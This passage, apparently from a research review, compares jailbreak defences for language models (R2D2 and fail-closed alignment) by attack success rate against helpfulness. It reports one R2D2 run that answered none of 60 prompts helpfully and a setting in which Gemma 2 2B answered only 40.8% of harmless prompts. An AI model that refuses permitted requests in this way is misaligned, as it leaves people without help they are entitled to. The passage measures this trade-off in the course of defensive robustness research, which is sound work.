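A single training run is enough to show that a model can score perfectly against attacks and still be useless. The model gave no helpful answer to any of 60 prompts, so its true rate of helpful answers to similar prompts is unlikely to be above about 5%. One run cannot show that R2D2 generally has this effect, because another model, random seed or mixture of training data might lead to a different balance between robustness and helpfulness.

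The audit is too small to measure finer differences. Fully helpful answers rose from 15% at step 250 to 25% at step 500, but this is an increase from 9 answers to 15, which could be chance. The rise in partly helpful answers, from 38 to 52, is more convincing. The model with ordinary fine-tuning gave fully helpful answers to only 21.7% of the prompts at step 500, so R2D2's low figure at that step probably reflects the limits of the underlying model more than damage from the defence.

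Fail-closed alignment has a similar trade-off, which Coalson and Hong control with λ, the weight on preserving answers to harmless prompts. With λ set to 0, Gemma 2 2B had an attack success rate of 0.1% but answered only 40.8% of harmless prompts. With λ set to 2, it answered 94.5%, and attack success rose only to 1.8%. The results may therefore differ from R2D2's partly because fail-closed alignment trains on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, which Lan and colleagues did not include in their R2D2 run. Training R2D2 with the same harmless data and testing both methods on the same model with adaptive attacks would show how much removing refusal directions adds.
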